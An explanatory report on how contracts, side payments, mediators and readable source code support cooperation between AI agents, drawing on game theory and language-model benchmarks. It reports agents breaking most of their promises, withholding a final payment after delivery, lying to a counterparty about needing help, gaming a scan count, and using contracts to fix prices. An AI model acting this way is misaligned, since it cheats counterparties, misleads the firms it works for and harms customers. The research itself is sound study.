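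Something similar could happen in the seller's warehouse. Suppose the dispatch system marks an order complete after 500 scans, and one packing agent reaches that number by having the same box scanned 500 times. Other packing agents that can see the order listed as complete may copy the method, even though each kept its contract when the firm tested it alone. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The firm could apply this by weighing the shipment before the system marks the order complete, and by testing the packing agents as a group with the records they will share.

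## Contracts that pay agents to cooperate

A buyer usually cannot weigh a seller's shipments or test the seller's packing agents as a group, as a firm can with its own, but the buyer and seller can agree on side payments that make cheating unprofitable. A theorem and a large set of tests on language models both suggest that such payments work well if somebody enforces them.

### How a side payment changes the game

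In the one-off pump deal, each side gets 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the two firms sign a contract under which a party that cheats alone must pay the other 1.5. The payoffs become these, with the buyer's number first:

| | Seller sends good parts | Seller sends scrap |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Buyer's payment bounces | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

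If the seller is honest, the buyer now gets 2 by paying and 1.5 by cheating. If the seller cheats, the buyer gets 1.5 by paying and 1 by cheating. Honesty is therefore the dominant strategy for both, since the seller's payoffs have the same structure. Each side can expect 1 without the contract and 2 with it, so both have a reason to sign.

To find how large the payment must be, let it be s instead of 1.5. A lone cheat then gets 3 − s, and its victim gets s. Honesty is better against an honest partner if 2 > 3 − s, and against a cheat if s > 1. Both conditions reduce to s > 1, because without the payment, cheating gains exactly 1 in either case. In a game where the two gains differ, the payment has to exceed the larger one.

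Unlike a fine, a side payment also compensates the victim. A buyer that pays and receives scrap ends up with 1.5 instead of 0. If the contract works, nobody cheats, so the side payment is never made.

The same reasoning applies to deposits in dollars. If a seller can gain $3,000 by selling the parts elsewhere, a $2,000 deposit would not stop it from doing so, but a $3,500 deposit would if the buyer could be sure of collecting it.

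### A theorem about binding payments

In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed such contracts for agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They studied Markov games, in which agents act repeatedly in a shared environment that their actions change. In a fishery, for example, each catch reduces the stock left for everyone. Before playing, the agents can agree on binding transfers of reward that depend on the state of the environment. Fishing boats might agree that any boat that fishes while the stock is low must pay the others.

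In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game, including points that the agents never expect to reach. According to the theorem, if every agent can observe the full state of the game and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every such equilibrium produces the highest total reward available, which rules out the equilibria in which everyone overfishes.

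The pump deal shows roughly why. Suppose the buyer proposes a contract and the seller can only accept or refuse. The seller gets 1 without a contract, so it will sign anything that gives it more. The buyer keeps the rest, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The largest total is 4, which they get when both are honest. The buyer therefore does best with a contract that makes both sides honest and gives the buyer nearly all of the gain. For example, the seller might owe the buyer 0.9 if both are honest, while a side that cheats alone owes the other 2.5. Honesty is dominant under these terms, and the seller gets 1.1 while the buyer gets 2.9.

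The theorem guarantees that the outcome is efficient, but not that it is fair. Tewolde and colleagues note that contracts of this type can divide the gains unequally.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell also trained agents on single-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma and on simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. They found that standard learning algorithms could reach socially optimal behavior once contracts were available. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), adds a proof that richer sets of contracts raise total reward even when agents see only part of the environment. An agent that learns by trial and error has to explore how everyone behaves under a contract before it can tell whether the contract is worth signing, and the paper introduces a training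 method to deal with this difficulty.

A language model can read the terms and reason about them without that training. *Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas* (Yocum, Christoffersen et al., 2023) tested contracts between language-model agents in the video game Minecraft and found preliminary evidence that they help agents cooperate.

### Four games and six models

Tewolde and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their finding that recent models almost always cheat when nothing supports cooperation was only the baseline. They then gave the same models several kinds of support, in four games where the players move simultaneously:

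- In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are those of the original pump deal.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to contribute to a pool, which the game multiplies by 1.5 and splits equally.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller gets the lower price plus $2 and the other gets the lower price minus $2, so each wants to undercut the other until both charge $2.
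- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a business, and the business decides whether to share its returns.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open-weight model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash in two versions, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

With repetition, the same players played each other every round, with an 80% chance of another round after each one, and saw the results of the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, and each agent saw its partner's recent record. A fuller version also showed the records of the partner's earlier partners.

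A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both agents delegate and defects if only one does. An agent can then delegate without the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Agents can also make conditional commitments without a third party by showing each other their source code.

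A contract attached a payment to each action. An agent that chose the action either received the payment from the other players or paid it to them. Payments had to be whole numbers. In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest contract that makes cooperation dominant leaves a cooperator 2 points better off relative to a defector.

The agents designed the mediators and contracts themselves. Each agent proposed one and then voted to approve as many proposals as it liked. The proposal with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then chose whether to sign the winning contract, which took effect only if everyone signed.

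The researchers ran every match-up of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions. They rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The table applies the same scale to each game:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
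| Reputation, fuller records | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, basic records | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Contracts had the highest average, but their lead over mediators comes almost entirely from the public goods game. The two were practically equal in the prisoner's dilemma, and both did worse than simple repetition in the trust game. The margins of error on the two averages also overlap, so the evidence that contracts are the best arrangement is weaker than the evidence that both kinds of binding arrangement did much better than reputation.

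Contracts probably did well in the public goods game because it has three players. When the game is repeated, a player can punish a free rider only by withholding its own contribution, which also hurts the third player, whereas a contract's payment can target the free rider alone.

The poor results for reputation matter because human traders rely on it heavily. When agents saw that their partner had defected in the last round, they defected 80–100% of the time. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Adding information about earlier partners made the results worse. The agents received these records as long nested lists. A simple rating like those on shopping sites might work better, but the researchers left that to future work.

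The developers of these models have since released stronger successors. The weakest models in the test had the most trouble with contracts, so the newer ones might do better, but they might also be better at writing contracts that favor their own side.

### When firms switch to better agents

Firms would probably stop using agents that earned them little. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this by starting with equal shares of all six models and increasing the share of the better-scoring ones over 1,000 steps. With no support for cooperation, the average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02 as the models that sometimes cooperated disappeared. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to about 1.00 with mediators and contracts. The researchers did not run this simulation for reputation, because partners changed every round.

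Competition between agents eliminated cooperation when agents gained by cheating and strengthened it when they did not. It also removed most of the difference between contracts and repetition. Contracts seem most useful in a mixed population, where an agent may meet a partner that plays badly.

The calculation reuses the payoffs from the original matches, so no model learned anything or tried a new strategy. It shows what happens when firms choose among six fixed agents, but not what would happen if developers trained new agents to exploit the contracts.

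### What the agents proposed and signed

In the public goods game, 94% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the other players did, and sometimes better. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% did. The trust game was harder, probably because its two players have different roles and need different incentives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a working contract for it 83% of the time, and the other models did so 50–67% of the time.

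Because the agents voted, a group needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won approval from every agent 70–90% of the time, and all the agents signed the winning contract even more often. The models mostly explained their final moves by citing their own payoffs and what the others would rationally do, so the contracts didn't depend on the agents being generous.

GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did worst with mediators, averaging 0.24 and 0.58, because they often failed to delegate even when delegating was the best choice. They did better with contracts, at 0.45 and 0.78. Once a contract is in force, an agent only has to compare the new payoffs. GPT-4o sometimes failed at simple comparisons too. In some cases it correctly identified the best move but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

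Contracts can also complicate an easy problem. In a fifth game, the stag hunt, an agent does best by cooperating as long as it expects the other to cooperate. Two agents that cooperate get 5 points each. Agents averaged 3.67 points with no support, 4.33 with contracts and at least 4.7 with every other kind of support. Qwen3-30B did no better with contracts than with no support. When agents only need to reassure each other, negotiating over payments may distract the weaker ones.

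A contract can also raise the group's total while leaving one member worse off. In the public goods game with contracts, the average payoff was 1.44 points out of a possible 1.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, less than the 1 point it would have received if nobody had contributed. The 0.85 estimate is very uncertain (±0.62), but the researchers also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts.

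In these games, refusing a good contract and defecting is still an equilibrium. This is consistent with the 2022 theorem, under which every equilibrium is efficient, because the signing rules differ. In the pump example above, the seller's answer to a single offer decides whether there is a contract, so it gains by accepting. In the later tests, the agents signed simultaneously, and one refusal voided the contract. An agent that expects the other to refuse gains nothing by signing, so if both expect refusal, they can both refuse. Capable agents should rarely end up in this equilibrium, since signing a good contract can benefit them and never leaves them worse off.

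### Promises that only one side makes

*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) shows that agents can fail to cooperate when each makes its own binding promises, such as "I will pay you if you cooperate", without a jointly signed contract. This can happen even when enforcement is free and everyone knows all the payoffs.

In their example, two players each decide whether to contribute to a shared good, such as a road between two firms. Contributing costs a player 5. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player, and the second adds 3 for each. If both contribute, they get 2 each. If only one contributes, that player gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither contributes, both get 0.

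If each firm promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, both contributing would be an equilibrium. But the first firm can do better by promising only 1.1 and contributing nothing itself. The second firm then gets 0.1 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so it contributes, and the first firm gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 instead of the 2 it would get if both contributed. The first firm can also cancel any payment the second has promised by promising to pay the same amount back.

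Either firm could use this trick to get nearly 3, but together they can never get more than 4. As a result, Jackson and Wilkie prove, no fixed pair of promises leads both firms to contribute in equilibrium. Each firm uses its promises to manipulate the other rather than to reach the best joint outcome.

Whether this happens depends on the payoffs. In the pump deal, a buyer that promised the seller 1.1 for good parts and then let its own payment bounce would get 3 − 1.1 = 1.9, slightly less than the 2 it gets when both are honest.

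Requiring everyone's signature prevents one side from imposing such a promise. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) proposes another solution, in which the promises grow in small steps. Suppose a buyer and a seller can keep their old ordering systems, which gives both 0, or switch to a new one. If only one switches, both lose 2. If both switch, the buyer gains 10 and the seller loses 3. The buyer should therefore pay the seller to switch. But if the buyer makes a single promise, it has no reason to offer more than 1. The seller would then lose 2 whether or not it also switched, and would be worse off than before the offer.

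Under Geffner and colleagues' rules, no agent may add more than a small amount, say 1, to its promises in each round, and another round takes place only if every agent agrees. The buyer can promise 1 more in each of six rounds. Both then switch systems, and the buyer gets 4 and the seller 3. If the buyer departs from this plan, the seller ends the rounds and both keep the old system. The cap ensures that no single promise can make keeping the old system a bad choice for the seller.

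They prove that this method can reach the highest total payoff in almost any game with a finite number of moves, provided everyone ends up better off than in the original equilibrium. Agents could still fail to find the right steps or disagree about how to split the gain.

### When enforcement is not perfect

In Tewolde and colleagues' tests, the software saw every move and transferred the points automatically, at no cost. Real enforcers make mistakes. Suppose an inspector catches a cheat with probability q and wrongly accuses an honest party with probability f, and that anyone the inspector accuses pays the other side s. In the pump deal, cheating gains 1 and raises an agent's expected payment by (q − f)s. Honesty is therefore dominant only if:

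(q − f)s > 1

If the inspector catches 80% of cheats and wrongly accuses 10% of honest parties, the payment must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so 1.5 is just enough. If the inspector catches only 70% of cheats, with the same rate of false accusations, the payment must exceed about 1.67. An inspector that accuses honest parties as often as it accuses cheats cannot deter anyone, no matter how large the payment is.

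A larger payment can make up for weak detection, but only if the cheat can afford it. One sample contract in the tests pays 18 points for a single action, which is more than an agent can earn in three of the four games. The software would have transferred the points regardless. But a seller's agent with an empty account could sign a contract with a $50,000 penalty and lose nothing by breaking it. The buyer would need a deposit or a solvent firm to sue.

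The agents also knew exactly how much each side could gain by cheating. When the buyer's agent negotiates the pump order, it doesn't know that another customer will offer $13,000 on day two. If it assumes no rival will pay more than $11,500, it may settle for a $2,000 deposit that turns out to be too small.

Contracts that work well for their signatories can harm others. In the traveler's dilemma, cooperation means two competing sellers both charge $5 instead of undercutting each other. Contracts raised the score in this game from 0.06 to 0.71, but customers would call the result price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion. A system that enforces contracts between agents would therefore need a way to refuse harmful ones.

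The test contracts were also unambiguous, since each consisted of one number per action. A contract for pump parts has to define "good parts" and "on time". Wyse and colleagues have tested whether agents can negotiate such terms in words or code.

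## Contracts that agents negotiate themselves

The players in Tewolde and colleagues' games all moved at once, but in most business deals one side has to spend money first and then rely on the other for days or months. A contract for such a deal has to cover a sequence of actions, and agents that trade without supervision have to work out the terms themselves.

### The hold-up problem

Suppose the 500 pump parts are a special design. The seller must spend $4,000 on a mould that is useless for any other customer, and then $5,000 on metal and labor. At the agreed price of $10,000, it expects a profit of $1,000. Once the seller has bought the mould, the buyer says it will pay only $6,000. The seller would lose $4,000 by walking away but only $3,000 by accepting, because the $6,000 more than covers the remaining $5,000 in costs. It therefore accepts. A seller that foresees this won't buy the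 mould, and both firms miss a profitable deal.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, cite an American court case from 1902. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco, who stopped work after reaching Alaska and demanded much higher pay. The company could not replace them during the short salmon season, so its manager agreed. The court ruled that the company did not owe the extra money. An agent that pays in advance faces the same risk and may have no court to turn to.

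### A board game with breakable promises

Wyse and colleagues built CT-Bench, a game around this problem. It is based on Colored Trails, an older game for studying how people and software bargain. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) describes a version of Colored Trails in which nothing enforces the players' agreements.

In CT-Bench, two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom right. To enter a square, a player must give up one chip of that square's color. Seven squares are red and seven are blue, while the start and the goal are green. Red begins with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, and otherwise gets nothing.

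In the main version, the players cannot swap chips. Instead, one player can promise to spend its own chips on some of the other's moves, usually in return for a similar promise. The player who made the promise decides whether to keep it only when the other tries to make the move. Suppose each player needs two chips from the other on a six-move route. If both keep their promises, each has ten chips left and scores 70. If Blue spends chips on Red's moves and Red then refuses to do the same for Blue, Red scores 80 and Blue gets 0.

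Of the 80 boards, both players need help on 20, only Blue needs help on 40, and neither needs help on 20. Six models from 2025 played the game: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama models and two Qwen models. They were told to be selfish and were given the best route for each player, so the game mainly tests bargaining.

### Three kinds of contract

Before the first move, the players had eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues compared three kinds, all of which use a separate language model as a judge:

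| Contract | What the players agree on | How the software carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | Who pays for which squares | The judge turns the deal into a structured list, both players confirm it, and a program moves the chips. A player that cannot pay scores zero. |
| Plain-language | Who pays for which squares | The judge rereads the whole negotiation at each move and decides whether the deal covers it. If so, a program moves the chip. |
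| Points | How many of its 20 goal points each player hands over if it finishes | A program transfers the points at the end. |

Each line of the coded list is a commitment in Singh's sense, with a debtor, a creditor and a condition. The points contract is a side payment. The players could still make breakable promises about moves their contract did not cover.

Two copies of GPT-4.1 negotiated this coded contract on a board where both needed help. The numbers give the row and column of each square, counting from zero:

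| Who pays | When | Squares |
|---|---|---|
| Blue pays a blue chip | Red enters | (0,1), (2,1), (3,2) |
| Red pays a red chip | Blue enters | (2,0), (3,1) |
| Red pays a green chip | Blue enters | (3,3), the goal |

An earlier draft promised Blue a red chip for the goal, which is green, and nothing for (3,1). Blue had caused the mistake by misreading the board, but it traced its route again and corrected the list. Blue also falsely claimed that it could reach the goal alone, and Red believed it. The claim did little harm, because each player ended up providing the chips for three of the other's moves. On the routes they discussed, both would score 70.

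### When coded contracts helped

| Contract | Joint score, as a share of the maximum | Both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% |
| Points | 0.78 | 62% |
| Plain-language | 0.75 | 57% |
| Coded | 0.89 | 79% |

Only the coded contracts made a large difference, and nearly all of the gain came from three models. Qwen-3-30B rose from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen-3-235B from 0.66 to 0.90 and GPT-4.1 from 0.72 to 0.88. The other three already scored between 0.84 and 0.97 without a contract, and their scores barely changed.

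The contracts did not make the models more honest. Qwen-3-30B broke 94% of its promises, whether it made them without a contract or alongside a coded one. It did better with the coded contract because fewer moves depended on its promises.

In another version of the game, the players swapped chips immediately, so neither had to trust the other to hand over chips later. Coded contracts raised the joint score only from 0.81 to 0.84 in this version, which suggests the contracts help mainly by solving the hold-up problem.

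In most games, each model played against a copy of itself. Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games between different models on boards where both players needed help. The table shows the average score of each player, with the first mover's score first:

| First mover and second mover | No contract | Coded contract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 0.0 and 8.0 | 54.0 and 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B and GPT-4.1 | 51.5 and 3.2 | 65.2 and 48.5 |
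| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 69.5 and 60.5 | 60.0 and 60.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 | 63.0 and 70.5 | 60.8 and 59.0 |

When Qwen-3-30B moved first, it kept only 6 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 usually failed to finish. A coded contract largely fixed this. Haiku 4.5 kept every promise it made to GPT-4.1, and in that pairing the contract lowered the combined score by 10 to 14 points. Each average covers only 20 boards, so the drop may be partly due to chance. Still, a coded contract seems most valuable with a partner that may break its promises, such as a stranger's agent.

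All six models are weaker than today's best. Five of them played each board only once per contract type, while GPT-4.1 played each board five times.

### Why plain language did worse

On boards where both players needed help, both finished in 79% of games with a coded contract, 61% with no contract and 46% with a plain-language contract. Weak enforcement cannot explain the 46% figure, because the software also carried out the plain-language contracts automatically.

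Wyse and colleagues think the agents relied too heavily on the contract and stopped trading. Both kinds of contract covered about 1.3 squares per player, but each player needed two chips from the other, so the players had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. They proposed 3.0 such arrangements per game and accepted 1.4 with a coded contract, compared with 1.4 proposed and 0.7 accepted with a plain-language one. Models that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time when it was in plain language and 74% when it was in code.

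Mistakes by the judge probably played a small part. Of 1,155 moves it approved under plain-language contracts, it was wrong about three. That check would not reveal wrongful refusals, but these were probably rare, because the players used about as many covered squares under either kind of contract.

The experiment doesn't show that code itself is better than language, because the coded contract gave the players a short list to confirm, while the plain-language contract was just the transcript of their negotiation. A player with a list can easily see that it has one of the two squares it needs. A list in plain English might have worked equally well, but Wyse and colleagues didn't test one.

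### Bargaining power

On the boards where only Blue needed help, coded contracts raised Blue's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to Red's. Red could have asked for a lot, since Blue would score nothing without Red's help. Yet in 49% of these contracts, each player agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to work out a favorable deal while also planning the new route it would allow.

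Points are easier to haggle over. In one negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1, Red asked for 20 points and Blue offered 5. Red came down to 18. Blue then proposed 15 but added that it would accept 18 if Red refused, so Red refused. Even at 18, Blue was much better off than without help, and Red would get 18 points for one or two chips worth 5 points each.

That should give Red a strong reason to keep its promises. But across all boards, points contracts reduced the share of broken promises only from 32% to 30%. The effect was larger where one player controlled both squares next to the goal and could abandon its partner after securing its own route. These players broke 30% of their promises at those squares without a contract and 21% with a points contract.

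Other experiments suggest that models make poor use of a strong bargaining position. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. People typically settled at $230,000, while two of the models typically settled at $225,000. Giving one side a better alternative or more time did not reliably improve its price.

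Newer models have a related weakness. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found that the better-informed side got the smaller share of the gains, contrary to standard theory. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could work out the other side's priorities but did not use this knowledge to get better terms. Sellers tended to concede without asking for anything in return.

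A stronger model tends to get better deals against models from the same company, but not always against other companies' models. Anthropic found that its larger model got better prices than its smaller one. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The stronger model also tended to do better within a family, but Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Capability mattered more for avoiding bad deals than for getting good prices. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. A firm with a weak agent should therefore have a program check that each contract is profitable before the agent signs it.

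### Terms that nobody wrote

The CT-Bench board is small, fully visible and never changes, which favors code because a list of squares can cover nearly everything that matters. Most business contracts, by contrast, are incomplete, meaning they do not specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives several reasons why contracts have gaps. People cannot foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time and money. Some facts cannot be proved to an outsider. Parties may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or because raising an issue would reveal something about themselves. For example, a seller that proposes a clause about cracked castings might make the buyer wonder how often its castings crack.

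People fill these gaps with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box carried across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. The worker knows that a court, an employer or other people would treat breaking the vase as wrong. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

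A coded contract has the same weakness as the robot's reward. Suppose the contract for the pump parts releases $10,000 after 500 scans by day five. If a storm closes the roads until day six, the code treats the seller as if it had failed to ship. If the parts arrive with the wrong coating, the code pays in full. A clause that requires parts "in good condition" and excuses delays outside the seller's control would handle both cases better, but somebody has to interpret it. Deciding whether a coating is acceptable is much harder than deciding whether an agreement mentions square (2,1), and both firms would have a financial stake in the decision.

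Code can also distort behavior by rewarding only what it can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists' research on teachers, who may neglect creative problem-solving if their pay depends on test scores. A bonus for early delivery could likewise lead the seller's agent to skip inspections. A contract is therefore sometimes better without a term that would be easy to enforce.

The parties could instead agree to fill the gaps later, but renegotiation makes hold-up possible. Holden and Malani argue that smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that make payments automatically, could impose agreed damages without a court. In the mould example, the buyer could put down a $5,000 deposit that goes to the seller unless the buyer pays the full price. The buyer would then lose $5,000 by cutting the price to save $4,000. But the program would also take the deposit from a buyer that withheld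 payment because the parts were faulty. The firms could use code for the deposit and name a person to rule on quality, but they would have to trust that person's judgment.

### Newer models without enforcement

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja et al., 2026) tested three much stronger models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, on contracts whose circumstances could change. A customer and a caterer negotiated in ordinary language and then carried out the deal over 11 simulated weeks. The customer paid in some weeks and the caterer delivered meals in others. In the harder versions, ingredient prices changed, food spoiled and some supplies never arrived. Nothing enforced the contract, and the two sides could not talk after signing it.

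The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. When uncertainty was high, the models did worse than a simple program that gradually lowered its demands. None of their contracts included terms for what would happen if something went wrong, such as a smaller payment after a short delivery. The models did add such terms when the prompt encouraged them to, but this barely improved the chance that the parties could fulfill the contract.

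Sajja and colleagues then gave the models ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that kept its side as long as the model did. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the customer, broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It averaged $366 in value, compared with $344 for a program that complied. As caterers, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 42% of games. They did so about as often when the contract was easy to fulfill, so difficulty was not the main cause.

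The prompts had told the models to maximize their own gains. When Sajja and colleagues instead told them not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, breaches became much rarer. The models also earned less, especially as caterers. A firm could give its agent such instructions, but it would profit from leaving them out, and the other side normally cannot see the agent's instructions.

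## Commitment by showing source code

An agent could make its promises believable by letting others read its instructions. If the buyer's agent were a short program that the seller could read, the seller would know before shipping whether the buyer was going to pay. Game theorists have studied this kind of commitment since the 1980s. It needs no deposit, penalty or court, but each side has to be sure that the program it reads is the one that will act.

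### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and then picks its player's move. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player could do better by replacing only its own.

In the one-off pump deal, each side gets 2 if both are honest and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat gets 3 and its victim gets 0. Suppose the buyer and the seller both submit this program:

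- If the other program's text is identical to this one, be honest.
- Otherwise, cheat.

The two programs have the same text, so both sides are honest and get 2. If the seller submits anything else, the buyer's program detects the difference and cheats. The seller then gets at most 1, so it has no reason to switch, and neither does the buyer. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with its own clique of identical copies.

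Readable code makes honesty possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two programs that always cheat are also an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee a fair deal either. Tennenholtz proves that programs can support any outcome of the original game in which each player gets at least its "threat point", the most it can secure when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the pump deal, the threat point is 1 for each side. The two programs could have the buyer always pay while the seller sends scrap 40% of the time. The buyer would then get 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average and the seller 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4, and either side would drop to 1 or less if it changed its program.

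CliqueBot is too strict to be very useful in practice. If the seller's programmer adds a comment, which the computer ignores, the texts no longer match and both sides cheat. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that the same thing happens if one firm writes the program in Python and the other in C++. The firms would have to agree on the exact text in advance and install every update at the same moment.

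### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues propose a program called FairBot that considers only what the other program will do, not how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will be honest with it. FairBot is honest if it finds a proof and cheats otherwise. A program that always cheats cannot exploit FairBot, because no such proof exists (assuming that FairBot's axioms never prove anything false).

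Two FairBots are also honest with each other, though this is less obvious. Each looks for a proof that the other will be honest, but the other's honesty depends on the result of its own search, so it seems that both will search until they give up and cheat. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none of them gave a correct answer with a valid argument at first.

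The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system of axioms can prove "if p is provable, then p is true" for some statement p, it can also prove p. The system can therefore prove this condition only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to be able to prove the condition for every statement.

For the two FairBots, let p be "both programs are honest". If p is provable, each program can find a proof that the other is honest, so both are honest and p is true. Anyone can confirm this implication by reading the code, so it is provable from the axioms. By Löb's theorem, p is then provable, so each FairBot finds a proof that the other is honest and is honest itself.

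The theorem itself has a short proof:

1. Logicians can construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then p is true".
2. Suppose L is provable. The system can then prove "if L is provable, then p is true". It can also check the proof of L, and so prove that L is provable. Together, these give a proof of p.
3. By assumption, p is true if it is provable. So if L is provable, p is true.
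4. Step 3 is the sentence L, so the system has now proved L.
5. Since L is provable, step 3 shows that p is true.

The FairBots avoid an endless loop because neither one runs the other. Each only looks for a finite proof about the other's code.

The default move matters a great deal. If a program is honest unless it can prove that the other side will cheat, then by the same argument, two copies of it prove that they will both cheat, and they do, even though the program sounds more trusting than FairBot. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets FairBot. Swapping "honest" and "cheat" throughout turns each program into the other, and turns every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. FairBot is never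 honest with a cheat, so it must be the one that cheats, and it exploits the other program even though both were designed to reward honesty.

Barasz and colleagues gave FairBot unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch proved that the result still holds if each program considers only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough, but the search would still take far too long in practice. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by proving theorems about them instead of running them. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) recalls an open tournament from 2013 in which programs could read each other's code. Attempts to analyze that code went so badly that the top three programs ignored it and played at random.

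### Cooperation by simulation

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does. But if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) solves this with a small amount of unconditional trust. With a small probability ε, the program is honest without simulating the other program. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

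When two copies of the program meet, each level of simulation has a chance ε of ending the chain. The program at the last level acts honestly and each program above it copies that move, so both sides act honestly. With ε at 0.05, the chain has 20 levels on average.

Suppose the seller switches to a program that always cheats. With probability ε, the buyer's program pays anyway and the seller gets 3. The rest of the time, the buyer's program copies the cheating and the seller gets 1. The seller's average is:

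3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

At ε = 0.05, the seller gets 1.10 by always cheating and 2 by being honest. Cheating only some of the time doesn't beat honesty either, as long as ε is below 0.5. A small ε limits what a cheat can take but makes the simulations longer:

| ε | A constant cheat gets | Its victim gets | Average levels when two copies meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 20 |
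| 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2 |

Unlike FairBot, this program can lose a little to a program that cheats, but it is much easier to run. Oesterheld (2022) proves in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that this program and FairBot are honest with each other, so one firm could use this program while the other uses FairBot. CliqueBot cheats against both.

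The method works less well with more than two parties. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that a program that must run more than one simulation may never finish. With three parties and ε at 0.05, each program would start two simulations 95% of the time, so the number of simulations would nearly double at every level.

### Language models that read and write programs

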